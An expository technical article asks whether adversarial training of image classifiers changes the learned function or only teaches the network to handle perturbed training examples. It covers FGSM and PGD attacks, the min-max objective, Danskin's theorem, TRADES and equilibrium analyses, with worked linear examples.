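# Does adversarial training change the learned function or only teach a network to classify perturbed examples?

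## What adversarial training is and what the disagreement is about

Adversarial training is a method for making a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into classes) resist inputs deliberately altered to fool it. During training, an attack algorithm alters each input to increase the classifier's error, and the training procedure then adjusts the classifier to reduce its error on the altered input. These two steps repeat until training ends. Researchers developed the method on image classifiers, and most of what they know about it comes from images. It often reduces accuracy on unaltered inputs somewhat, but *MemLoss* (2025), which proposes reusing old attack inputs, still describes it as the most prominent defence against such attacks.

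Adversarial training always changes the learned function in a literal sense, because every update to a network's parameters changes the function it computes. People disagree about whether the change is limited to the training images and images close to them, or extends to images the network was not trained on. If it does extend, they also disagree about what kind of change it is.

### Classifiers and the inputs that fool them

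An image classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. A 32-by-32-pixel colour image, the format used in the CIFAR-10 dataset, is a list of 3,072 numbers, or a point in a 3,072-dimensional space. The classifier is a function $f_\theta$ that takes such a point $x$ and returns a probability for each class, and it predicts the class with the highest probability. The parameters $\theta$ are the adjustable numbers inside the network.

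The loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ measures how badly the classifier does on input $x$ when the correct label is $y$. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. It is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9, and about 4.6 when it is 0.01. Ordinary training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters, which gives how fast the loss would rise as each parameter increases. It then moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

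An attack instead holds the parameters fixed and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, written $\nabla_x L$. This gradient has one slope for each number in the image. If a slope is positive, raising the corresponding number slightly raises the loss.

A classifier divides the space of inputs into regions with different labels, and the decision boundary is the set of inputs where the label changes. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly, on purpose, so that the classifier gets it wrong. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020), a review of the field, uses a geometric picture throughout, in which the attacker looks for a point close to the original image but on the other side of the boundary.

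The perturbation set defines what counts as a "slight" alteration. It contains every alteration the attacker may make, usually every change $\delta$ whose size $\|\delta\|$ is at most a radius $\varepsilon$. The norm is the rule for measuring size. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single number in the image, and the $\ell_2$ norm is ordinary straight-line distance. The ball around a data point contains every input that the allowed alterations can reach from it (under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, this ball is a cube). A common choice for CIFAR-10 is an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255, which lets the attacker move each of the image's 3,072 numbers up or down by at most 8 of its 255 brightness steps.

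*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains why such small changes can do so much harm, using a classifier that computes a weighted sum of its inputs. If the attacker moves each of $n$ inputs by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that pushes the score towards a wrong answer, the score changes by $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. For the CIFAR-10 figures above, $\varepsilon n$ is about 96, so the invisible change shifts the score as much as moving 96 typical inputs from one end of their range to the other. Random noise of the same size has no such effect, because its contributions mostly cancel.

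### The attacks and the training loop

The same argument gives the cheapest attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The sign function replaces each slope with +1 or −1, so every number in the image moves by the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. If the loss were a linear function of the input throughout the ball, this single step would find the point in the ball where the loss is highest. The loss of a real network is not linear, so a step based on the slopes at the original image can miss that point.

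Projected gradient descent (PGD) copes with the bending by taking many small steps and measuring the slope again after each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $x^t$ is the altered image after $t$ steps, $\alpha$ is the step size and $\mathcal{S}$ is the perturbation set. The projection $\Pi$ brings the image back to the ball whenever a step has left it, which under the $\ell_\infty$ norm means clipping each number to within $\varepsilon$ of its original value. The search commonly begins at a random point of the ball. (The word "descent" is there because raising the loss is the same as descending on its negative.)

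With either attack in hand, the training loop runs as follows.

1. Take a batch of training images with their correct labels.
2. Attack each image, using the network's present parameters, to get an altered image inside its ball. This is the inner attack.
3. Give the altered image the label of the original, and compute the network's loss on it.
4. Change the parameters a little so as to lower that loss. This is the outer step.
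5. Take the next batch and repeat, attacking the network as it now stands.

Nearly all the extra computation comes from the inner attack. Each PGD step needs its own gradient, and *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) still describes several such steps as the common way to run the attack.

Two measurements recur in the experiments. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share of test images, or training images where the text says so, that it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and radius.

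### From extra training data to an optimisation problem

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial example". They found one near every image they tried, on every network they studied. On handwritten digits, random noise strong enough to make the images barely readable still left 51% of them correctly classified, while adversarial changes about a sixteenth that size left none correctly classified. They also mixed adversarial examples from a continually renewed pool into the training data, to improve accuracy on ordinary digits. The test error of a small network fell below 1.2%, against 1.6% with a standard penalty on large weights. The improvement appeared only when they attacked the outputs of the network's inner layers as well as the images.

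Their attack was slow, which limited such experiments. FGSM was fast enough for Goodfellow and colleagues to attack the current network throughout training. They minimised the average of the losses on each clean image and its altered copy. The error of their digit classifier on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. When they trained instead on images with random changes of the same maximum size, the error was 86.2% for one kind of noise and 90.4% for another. Extra variety near the training images was therefore not enough, and the alterations had to be ones that the network currently got wrong. Some adversarial examples still fooled the new network, and its average confidence in the wrong answer on those examples was 81.4%.

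Goodfellow and colleagues had noted that their procedure amounts to minimising a worst-case error. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) started from that idea in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They fixed a set of allowed perturbations, then looked for the parameters that minimise the worst loss any of them can cause, which is called the min-max problem. FGSM and PGD both approximate the search for the worst perturbation, FGSM crudely and PGD more carefully. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network only on PGD examples, with seven steps per attack. It classified 87.3% of clean images correctly, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven-step PGD and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD.

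Adversarial training can be described as adding perturbed examples to the training data, which raises the question of which examples the network has learned to handle. It can also be described as minimising the worst-case loss over a whole ball around each training image. The questions then are what sort of function has a low worst-case loss, and whether that loss stays low around images outside the training set.

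### Four things that "learning to classify bad examples" can mean

The sceptical view that a network only learns to classify perturbed examples covers three different possibilities, and the claim that the function changes more widely is a fourth. We can tell the four apart by testing the network on training images and new images separately, and against attacks other than the one used in training.

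| What the network has learned | Training images | New images | Stronger attack within the same ball | Different kind of attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particular perturbed points | Correct on altered copies already used; a fresh attack can succeed | No gain | Fails, even on training images | Fails, even on training images |
| Whole balls around training points | Resistant throughout each ball | Good clean accuracy, no gain in robust accuracy | Still resistant on training images only | Resistant on training images only while the alteration stays in the ball |
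| The signature of one attack | Resistant to that attack | Resistant to that attack | Resistance collapses | Resistance collapses unless the signature is the same |
| A function that differs on unseen inputs too | Resistant | Resistant | Much of the resistance remains | Depends on what has changed |

At least for PGD training, the easiest possibility to set aside is that the network memorises particular perturbed points, which is perhaps what the sceptical phrase first suggests. PGD training makes new altered images on every pass, and with a random starting point it almost never repeats one. A network that had only stored old images would fail when the attack searched the ball again. But in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021) found that PGD training on CIFAR-10 brought robust accuracy on the training images to almost 100%, measured with a ten-step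 attack on the trained network.

That result is fully compatible with memorising whole balls, or robust memorisation. Li and Li (2023), in *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, wrote down a classifier that does exactly this. Take two classes labelled +1 and −1, training points $X_1, \dots, X_N$ with labels $y_1, \dots, y_N$, and an ordinary classifier $f_{\text{clean}}$ that is accurate but easy to attack. Write $B(X_i, \varepsilon)$ for the ball around the $i$-th training point, and $\mathbb{1}\{\cdot\}$ for a switch that equals 1 when the condition in the braces holds and 0 otherwise. Then set

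$$f(X) = f_{\text{clean}}(X)\Big(1 - \mathbb{1}\big\{X \in \textstyle\bigcup_i B(X_i, \varepsilon)\big\}\Big) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\, \mathbb{1}\big\{X \in B(X_i, \varepsilon)\big\}$$

Inside a training ball, the first term is zero and the sum returns the stored label. Everywhere else, the old, vulnerable classifier determines the output. If balls of opposite classes do not overlap, no attack confined to the ball can succeed on a training image. On new images, clean accuracy is good but robust accuracy is poor. The formula proves that such a classifier exists, but not that training produces anything like it.

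An attack signature is a regularity in the way one algorithm alters images. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) reported a clear case in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, using ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. After training on FGSM examples, their network classified FGSM-altered images more accurately than clean ones. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its step, so the pattern it adds contains information about that label. They concluded that the network had learned to use this information, and called the effect label leaking. It disappeared with attacks that do not use the correct label, and also with attacks that take many steps.

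Removing the leak did not make the robustness general. Their main network trained on a one-step attack that pushes each image towards the class the network rates least likely, without using the true label. With changes of up to 8 brightness levels, its accuracy under this attack was 74.5%, compared with 27.2% for an ordinarily trained network. Under the many-step version of the attack, the accuracies were 3.0% and 1.8%, respectively.

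Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, examined that network and found something subtler than a learned signature. Its loss curved so sharply close to each image that the slope there no longer pointed towards damaging alterations, and the one-step attack had become feeble. One-step examples computed on the network itself fooled it 26.6% of the time, while examples borrowed from a different, undefended network did so 36.3% of the time. For an ordinary network of the same design the order was the other way round, with 69.6% for its own examples and 43.8% for the borrowed ones. This is a case of gradient masking, in which a network's gradients mislead attacks although adversarial examples remain nearby. In the table it belongs with the attack signature, since it too gives high scores under the training attack, on new images as well as old, and a collapse under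 a better one. (The collapse can also set in abruptly in the middle of one-step training, which researchers call catastrophic overfitting.)

Good results on test images therefore do not by themselves show that the function has changed in the relevant way. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues call robustness "true" when it comes from a decision boundary that lies farther from the data, and "false" when a defence only blocks a specific attack or hides the weakness. A stronger attack within the same perturbation ball distinguishes the two much better than repeating the training attack. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues lost only about four percentage points of accuracy when the attack went from seven steps to twenty, which is hard to explain if the network had only learned to recognise the training attack's signature.

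An attack of a different kind from the one used in training is a less straightforward test. A perturbation that is small in the $\ell_2$ norm may be concentrated on a few pixels and so fall outside the $\ell_\infty$ ball. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues report that training against one norm need not help against another. Such a failure doesn't prove memorisation, because training can change the function on every unseen image but only in the directions it covered. Success on new images would be stronger evidence against memorisation, because memorising the balls around the training images gives no reason to expect it.

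One network can also fit more than one row of the table. PGD training reaches nearly perfect robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 training images and roughly 50% on test images. Robust test accuracy would be close to that of an undefended network if training produced only robust memorisation, and close to the training accuracy if the change carried over completely to new images. The actual figure is far from both, which is a large part of why the disagreement has lasted.

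### The three main views

Proponents of the memorisation view argue that the network becomes resistant to adversarial examples mainly by fitting the neighbourhoods of individual training images. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) argues this for the images that are hardest to learn. Proponents connect this with robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy falls on test data while it still rises on training data.

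According to the smoothing view, training on worst-case alterations works like a penalty on functions that change too sharply or have overly intricate decision boundaries. *Duality for the Adversarial Total Variation* (2026) develops this connection mathematically for problems with two classes.

On the changed-features view, an ordinary network relies partly on patterns that predict the label well but that a tiny change to the input can reverse, and adversarial training makes the network rely on sturdier patterns instead. *Memorization in deep learning* (2024), a survey, traces adversarial vulnerability to the easily reversed patterns, known as "non-robust features".

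## The min-max problem and how training approximates it

Mądry and colleagues put the aim of adversarial training into one formula, and most later arguments about the method start from it:

$$\min_\theta \rho(\theta), \qquad \rho(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is the highest loss in the ball around one image, and the expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages it over $\mathcal{D}$, the distribution of images and labels. Ordinary training has the same form without the inner maximum.

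Minimising a worst case is the subject of robust optimisation, a branch of mathematics that looks for decisions that remain acceptable under the worst data that could occur. Mądry and colleagues trace such formulations to the statistician Abraham Wald, who published a paper in 1945 on decision rules that minimise the maximum risk.

### The guarantee, and the points it covers

A low value of $\rho$ rules out successful attacks on most images, whatever algorithm the attacker uses. A classifier gets an input wrong only if it gives the correct class a probability of one half or less, so the cross-entropy loss on a misclassified input is at least $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. If the worst loss in a ball is lower than that, the ball contains no adversarial example. Because $\rho$ is the average of these worst losses, a value of 0.01 means that at most about 1.4% of images can have an adversarial example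 in their ball. If $\rho$ is zero, the classifier is robust to every alteration in the perturbation set, though not necessarily to others.

Nobody can compute an average over the whole distribution, so training uses the $N$ images it has:

$$\hat\rho(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{\delta_i\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x_i+\delta_i, y_i)$$

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a general theory of deep learning, treats this replacement as the method's central algorithmic idea. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, also write the sum as a single min-max problem in which one attacker chooses all $N$ alterations together. The two versions are equal because each alteration affects only its own term. This is also why the training loop can attack each image separately.

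The training objective averages over only the training images, so its guarantee covers only those images. If $\hat\rho$ is nearly zero, the balls around the training images contain no adversarial examples, but nothing follows about any other image. Li and Li's stored-label classifier shows how far the training and population values can differ. It returns the right label throughout every training ball and uses a vulnerable classifier everywhere else. With confident outputs, its training value is close to zero, while its population value is as high as the vulnerable classifier's. A classifier that resists attack on every image could have exactly the same training value, so the objective cannot be used to distinguish between the memorisation view and its rivals. Which kind of function is learned depends on what a given network and training procedure tend to produce.

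The size of the network also limits how low the min-max value can go. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks trained against PGD learned to predict the same class for every image, although the same networks were accurate after ordinary training. Larger networks reached lower values. A good solution to the min-max problem can therefore be a poor classifier if the network is too small to separate the perturbation balls.

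### A case with an exact answer

For a linear classifier with two classes, the inner maximum has a formula. The classifier predicts the label +1 or −1 according to the sign of the score $w \cdot x$. Its margin on an example with true label $y$ is $m = y\,(w\cdot x)$, which is positive when the prediction is correct. The logistic loss, the two-class version of cross-entropy, is $\ln(1+e^{-m})$.

The argument of Goodfellow and colleagues about weighted sums gives the worst alteration under the $\ell_\infty$ norm. It moves every coordinate by the full $\varepsilon$ against the correct class, so that $\delta_i = -y\varepsilon\operatorname{sign}(w_i)$, and it lowers the margin by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights, written $\|w\|_1$ and called the $\ell_1$ norm. The worst loss is therefore

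$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} \ln\!\big(1+e^{-y\,w\cdot(x+\delta)}\big) = \ln\!\big(1+e^{-y\,w\cdot x+\varepsilon\|w\|_1}\big)$$

which is the form that Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, use for their analysis. The extra term $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$ looks like a penalty on large weights, and the smoothing view looks for a counterpart of it in deep networks.

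A linear classifier with weights $w=(2,\,-1)$ gives the input $x=(1,\,0.5)$, labeled +1, a margin of $2\times1-0.5=1.5$ and a logistic loss of 0.20. If an attacker can change each coordinate by at most $\varepsilon=0.25$, the worst attack lowers the margin by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1=0.25\times3=0.75$, to 0.75, and raises the loss to 0.39. It lowers the first coordinate and raises the second, moving the input to $(0.75,\,0.75)$.

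Now suppose the trainer stores this point in a list of bad examples and looks for weights that handle it. The weights $w'=(-1,3)$ classify both $x$ and the stored point correctly, and they do better than $w$ on the stored point. But the signs of the weights have changed, so the worst direction has changed too, and a new attack moves $x$ to $(1.25,\,0.25)$.

| Point | Margin under $w=(2,-1)$ | Loss | Margin under $w'=(-1,3)$ | Loss |
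|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, (1, 0.5) | 1.5 | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| Worst point for $w$, (0.75, 0.75) | 0.75 | 0.39 | 1.5 | 0.20 |
| Worst point for $w'$, (1.25, 0.25) | 2.25 | 0.10 | −0.5 | 0.97 |

$w'$ misclassifies the new point. A classifier can do well on every adversarial example collected so far and still misclassify another one in the same ball, so the training loop has to run the attack again after every update.

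On data that a linear classifier can separate, ordinary gradient descent on the logistic loss gradually turns the weights towards the max-margin direction, the one whose boundary lies farthest from the nearest training point. In *Robustifying Binary Classification to Adversarial Perturbation*, Salehi and Hassibi (2020) worked out the direction for min-max training when the attacker may move each point a limited straight-line distance. If this radius $\varepsilon$ is the same for all points and smaller than the distance from the max-margin boundary to the nearest point, the direction is the same, so adversarial training ends with the classifier that ordinary training would have produced. The direction can change when the radii differ, because the boundary has to leave more room around points with a larger radius.

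Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the direction of the weights can change even when every example has the same perturbation radius. Feng and Paudice give an example with two points, $(0.5,\,0.25)$ and $(0.5,\,0.5)$, both labelled +1, and $\varepsilon=0.25$. Ordinary training tends towards weights proportional to $(2,1)$. Min-max training tends towards $(1,0)$, because the attacker can reduce the second coordinate of the first point to zero, so that coordinate doesn't help in the worst case. The boundary turns by about 27 degrees, which changes the predicted label of some inputs arbitrarily far from the two training points.

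In this small example, adversarial training changes the function everywhere. This alone doesn't show that it does the same in deep networks, because a linear classifier has only one straight boundary and cannot memorise a separate ball around each training example.

### Updating at the attacked point

A deep network has no such formula, so training updates the parameters using the loss at the point that PGD finds. This update needs justification because the worst point depends on the parameters, so a step that lowers the loss at the current worst point might raise it elsewhere in the ball.

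Mądry and colleagues took their justification from Danskin's theorem, a classical result about the slope of a maximum. Fix one image, write $g(\theta,\delta)$ for the loss under alteration $\delta$, and let $\phi(\theta)=\max_\delta g(\theta,\delta)$ be the worst loss. Let $\Delta^*(\theta)$ be the set of alterations that attain this maximum. If $g$ is smooth enough in $\theta$ and the perturbation set is closed and bounded, the rate at which $\phi$ changes when the parameters move in a direction $h$ is

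$$\phi'(\theta; h) = \max_{\delta\in\Delta^*(\theta)} h\cdot\nabla_\theta\, g(\theta,\delta)$$

When there is only one worst alteration $\delta^*$, the formula reduces to $\nabla\phi(\theta)=\nabla_\theta\,g(\theta,\delta^*)$, so the gradient of the worst loss is the gradient of the ordinary loss at the attacked point. A small change in the parameters may shift the worst point slightly, but near a maximum such a shift barely changes the loss, so we can ignore it when computing the gradient.

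The linear example behaves this way. The gradient at $(0.75,\,0.75)$ is about $(-0.24,\,-0.24)$, and a step of size 1 against it changes the weights from $(2,-1)$ to $(2.24,-0.76)$, which lowers the worst-case loss from 0.39 to 0.28.

Mądry and colleagues also considered cases where several perturbations maximize the loss. They claimed in a corollary that the gradient at any one of them, if it isn't zero, gives a descent direction, meaning that a small enough step against it lowers the maximum loss. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, gave a counterexample in which the step raises the maximum loss however small the learning rate is.

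When two alterations tie for the highest loss, training on only one of them can raise the worst-case loss. Suppose the gradients of the loss with respect to two parameters are $(1,2)$ for the first alteration and $(1,-2)$ for the second. If PGD returns the first, training moves the parameters in the direction $-(1,2)$. The first loss changes at the rate $-(1\times1+2\times2)=-5$, but the second changes at the rate $-(1\times1-2\times2)=+3$, so the worst-case loss rises. A step along $-(1,0)$ would have lowered both losses at the rate of 1.

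In this example, the original proof checks that the worst loss rises in the direction $+(1,2)$ and wrongly infers that it must fall in the opposite direction. The inference is valid for a smooth function, but the maximum of two functions can have a kink where they are equal, and at a kink the function can rise in both directions. *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, a set of lecture slides by Cevher, gives a smaller case with a single parameter $t$, a loss $t\delta$, and $\delta$ allowed to range from −1 to 1. The worst loss is $|t|$, which has its minimum at $t=0$, where every $\delta$ is a maximiser. If the attacker returns $\delta=1$ there, the gradient is 1, and the update moves $t$ away from its best value.

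Latorre and colleagues proposed a fix, Danskin's Descent Direction, which uses several adversarial examples of the same image. The method searches for the best weighted combination of the gradients from these examples, as *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains when it applies the idea to language tasks. In the example with two alterations, equal weights give $(1,0)$, the direction that lowers both losses. On CIFAR-10, the method raised robustness faster than PGD training early in training and was more stable.

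That advantage depended on the type of network. The theory assumes a smooth loss, but most image networks use ReLU units, which put kinks in the loss because they output zero for negative inputs and the input itself otherwise. These networks also use batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network during training. PGD training still did better in networks with both, and Latorre and colleagues write that current theory cannot explain this.

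The objection removes a proof but doesn't change the practical results of PGD training. Mądry and colleagues had already granted that the theorem's conditions don't strictly hold, because of the kinks and because PGD returns only approximate maximisers. They relied instead on seeing the loss on adversarial examples fall steadily during training. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) takes the same position, calling adversarial training a heuristic that works well in practice. *Towards a constructive framework for control theory* (2025) contains a theorem for approximate maximisers, but it also assumes a continuously differentiable function, which a ReLU network is not.

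### How close the attack comes to the worst point

Danskin's theorem applies to the highest loss in the whole ball. PGD increases the loss step by step from its starting point, so it may stop at a local maximum, where the loss is higher than at nearby points but lower than somewhere else in the ball.

To find out how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues took five test images from CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. For each image, they ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points in the ball until the loss levelled off. The final losses for each image clustered tightly, with no outliers, in both ordinary and adversarially trained networks. They were much lower in the adversarially trained ones.

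The maxima lay about as far apart as two random points of the ball, and their directions from the original image were nearly at right angles. On the line between two maxima, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above the loss at a random point. From this, Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much higher losses than PGD does. They also noted that the experiment could not rule out isolated higher maxima that gradients do not lead to.

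If the clustering is general, the inner attack finds a loss nearly as high as an exact search would. But the clustering also makes the objection of Latorre and colleagues harder to dismiss, because many distant maxima with almost the same loss resemble the tie in the two-gradient example. Cevher cites similar measurements as evidence that the worst alteration is typically not unique. In a near tie, a very small step against one gradient still lowers the worst loss, but a step of ordinary size may take the parameters past the point where another maximum becomes the higher one.

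Runs of the attack that reach similar losses can still succeed on different images. The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, trained with a radius of 0.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, classified 93.2% of test digits correctly under one run of 40-step PGD, but 89.3% under 100-step PGD with 20 restarts. The longer search found adversarial examples that the single run had missed for nearly 4% of the test digits.

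Liang and colleagues found signs that attacks often stop too early. They ran two of the methods in AutoAttack, a standard package for measuring robust accuracy, for up to 500 steps on 88 images from CIFAR-10 and up to 1,000 steps on 85 images from a 100-class part of ImageNet. For many images, the methods found their best result after the point at which the package stops by default, and the number of steps needed varied a good deal between images. These late improvements may be small, which would make them compatible with the levelling off that Mądry and colleagues saw.

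The loss that an imperfect attack finds is never higher than the true worst loss. Training therefore minimises a lower bound on the objective, and a low bound does not guarantee that the ball is safe. The search may have missed a dangerous point, as *From Approximation to Emergence* also warns. Parameters that make the attack miss high-loss points lower the bound just as well as parameters that make the ball safe, and one-step attacks sometimes lead training to the first kind.

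Mądry and colleagues offer a partial answer. Even if PGD finds only a local maximum, that point is the global maximum of some smaller region within the ball. The theorem then supports treating the update as progress against an attacker confined to that region, although the problem of ties remains there. This is a reasonable explanation of why training helps at all, but it falls well short of the guarantee for the whole ball.

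### Whether attacker and trainer should use the same loss

Even an attack that finds the highest cross-entropy in the ball can still miss an adversarial example. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) point out in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* that the goal is to reduce the classification error, which is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. Gradients are useless for this because the error jumps between the two values. Ordinary training uses cross-entropy instead. This is safe because cross-entropy is, up to a constant factor, an upper bound on the error, so making it small makes the error small too.

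The attacker wants to raise the error, and raising an upper bound on the error does not necessarily do so. Suppose a network has ten classes and an attacker can produce one of two outputs. In the first, the correct class gets a probability of 0.11, one wrong class gets 0.09, and the other eight get 0.10 each. The prediction is still correct, and the loss is 2.21. In the second, the correct class gets 0.49 and one wrong class gets 0.51, so the prediction is wrong, but the loss is only 0.71. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy chooses the first output and fails. This example follows one that Robey and colleagues give for a general number of classes.

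Their remedy is to let the attacker maximise something else. For each wrong class $j$, define

$$M_j(\delta) = f_\theta(x+\delta)_j - f_\theta(x+\delta)_y$$

where $f_\theta(x+\delta)_j$ is the network's score for class $j$. The attacker searches the ball for the highest $M_j$, separately for every wrong class, and keeps the alteration with the highest result. If that result is positive, the alteration is an adversarial example. If the true maximum is zero or less, none exists in the ball. The trainer then lowers the cross-entropy at the chosen point, as before. Since the two players now optimise different quantities, one player's gain no longer equals the other's loss, and the game is no longer zero-sum. The price is one search for each wrong class, so nine per image on CIFAR-10.

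If the true worst cross-entropy in a ball is below $\ln 2$, the ball contains no adversarial example, as shown above, whatever quantity the attacker was maximising. Robey and colleagues therefore go too far, at least for the exact problem, when they conclude that the usual formulation voids all guarantees on robustness. The mismatch between cross-entropy and classification error is harmful when the worst loss stays high, as it does for many CIFAR-10 images, because the attack may then produce images that the network classifies correctly but with low confidence. With two classes the mismatch disappears, since cross-entropy then depends only on the difference between the two scores.

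The experiments suggest that the mismatch has a limited effect on how robust a network becomes. On CIFAR-10, the new method reached about the same robustness as standard adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues had also attacked their CIFAR-10 network using a loss that Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner had proposed, based on the difference between scores. The network's accuracy was 46.8% after 30 steps of this attack and 45.8% after 20 steps of PGD on cross-entropy. So the loss that was better in principle produced slightly fewer adversarial examples, at least in a single run per image.

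Unlike standard adversarial training, Robey and colleagues' method showed no robust overfitting. They infer that robust overfitting comes from using the wrong loss for the attacker. If they are right, the memorisation view loses some of its support, because its proponents cite robust overfitting as evidence.

TRADES, a widely used variant that Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, changes the objective in another way. It separates accuracy on the original image from stability in the ball around it:

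$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[L(\theta,x,y) + \beta\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} \mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

Here $f_\theta(x)$ is the class probabilities. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and equals $\sum_k p_k\ln(p_k/q_k)$ for probabilities $p$ and $q$. The number $\beta$ sets how much stability counts relative to accuracy. In the linear example, the weights $(2,-1)$ give the correct class a probability of 0.82 at the original point and 0.68 at the worst point. The divergence between the two outputs is about 0.05, so the TRADES loss is $0.20+0.05\beta$.

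The attacker in TRADES looks for the alteration that changes the network's output most, whether or not the original output was correct, so it doesn't need the correct label. The second term is zero only if the output is constant throughout the ball, so TRADES penalizes local variation in the function more explicitly than the objective of Mądry and colleagues does. It is still a min-max problem over a single quantity, because the first term doesn't depend on the alteration. The objection of Robey and colleagues also still applies, because the alteration that changes the probabilities most may not change the predicted class.

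### What "saddle point" promises

Mądry and colleagues call their objective a saddle point problem. In game theory, a saddle point, or Nash equilibrium, is a pair of choices such that neither player can do better by changing only their own. Here the choices are a set of parameters and a rule for altering images. The min-max objective doesn't require a saddle point, because the trainer commits to parameters first and the attacker then responds. The trainer can have a best choice of parameters even if no saddle point exists.

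Whether an equilibrium exists depends on the rules of the game. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2022) cites a result by Pinot and colleagues that none exists when both players are deterministic. That result assumes the attacker leaves an image alone if altering it would not change the prediction. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) proves that approximate equilibria exist if both players may choose at random among several strategies. Adversarial training normally produces a single deterministic network, so this proof does not cover the usual case.

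Balcan and colleagues drop the assumption that the attacker holds back, and study a simple game in which an equilibrium exists but adversarial training can fail to reach it. The classifier is linear, with a penalty on large weights. Each feature of the input has an average value of $+\mu$ in one class and $-\mu$ in the other. They call a feature non-robust if $|\mu|\le\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the most the attacker can change it. In each round, the attacker picks the worst alteration for the current classifier, and the trainer then finds the best classifier for the altered data.

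Suppose a feature has an average of $\mu=0.1$ for the class +1, and an attacker can shift it by up to $\varepsilon=0.25$. If the classifier gives the feature a positive weight, the attacker shifts it against the correct class, and its average becomes $0.1-0.25=-0.15$. The feature now indicates the opposite class, so the trainer gives it a negative weight. The attacker then reverses direction, the average becomes $0.1+0.25=0.35$, and the trainer makes the weight positive again. Balcan and colleagues prove that the weight of a non-robust feature never keeps the same sign from one round to the next. With enough such features and a strong enough penalty, the classifier relies on them in every round and never converges.

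At the equilibrium, every non-robust feature has zero weight. An attacker can keep these weights at zero by exactly cancelling each feature's average, so the trainer gains nothing by using the feature. The training procedure instead always perturbs by the full $\varepsilon$, which gives the trainer a false pattern to fit.

The cycle has the same cause as the earlier failure of the fixed list. In each round, the trainer fits the classifier completely to points altered to be worst for the previous classifier. Practical adversarial training instead makes one small update and then attacks again. For a linear classifier, this is gradient descent on the closed-form worst loss, which has no local minima other than global ones. Balcan and colleagues confirm that minimising the closed form directly leads to a robust classifier in their game. Their result is therefore mainly a warning about training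 on attacks made against an earlier version of the network. *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (2023) observes that the existing equilibrium analyses all concern toy models, such as linear classifiers with normally distributed features, so it remains open how much of the cycling occurs in deep networks.

Recent progress on convergence has mostly been in simplified settings. In the linear case, Feng and Paudice proved that gradient descent on the worst-case loss converges to the robust max-margin direction for any constant step size. Earlier proofs needed steps that were exponentially small in the number of coordinates in each input. Convergence is very slow, though. The error in the direction shrinks like $\ln\ln t/\ln t$ after $t$ steps, and the two-point example shows that this rate cannot be improved. The formula gives about 0.19 after a million steps and 0.12 after a trillion.

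The worst-case loss also falls less steadily during training than the ordinary loss. With large steps, the loss in ordinary logistic regression fluctuates at first and then falls steadily, but in the adversarial version it can keep rising from time to time indefinitely. For any number of steps fixed in advance, Feng and Paudice construct a dataset on which the loss is still well above its minimum after that many steps.

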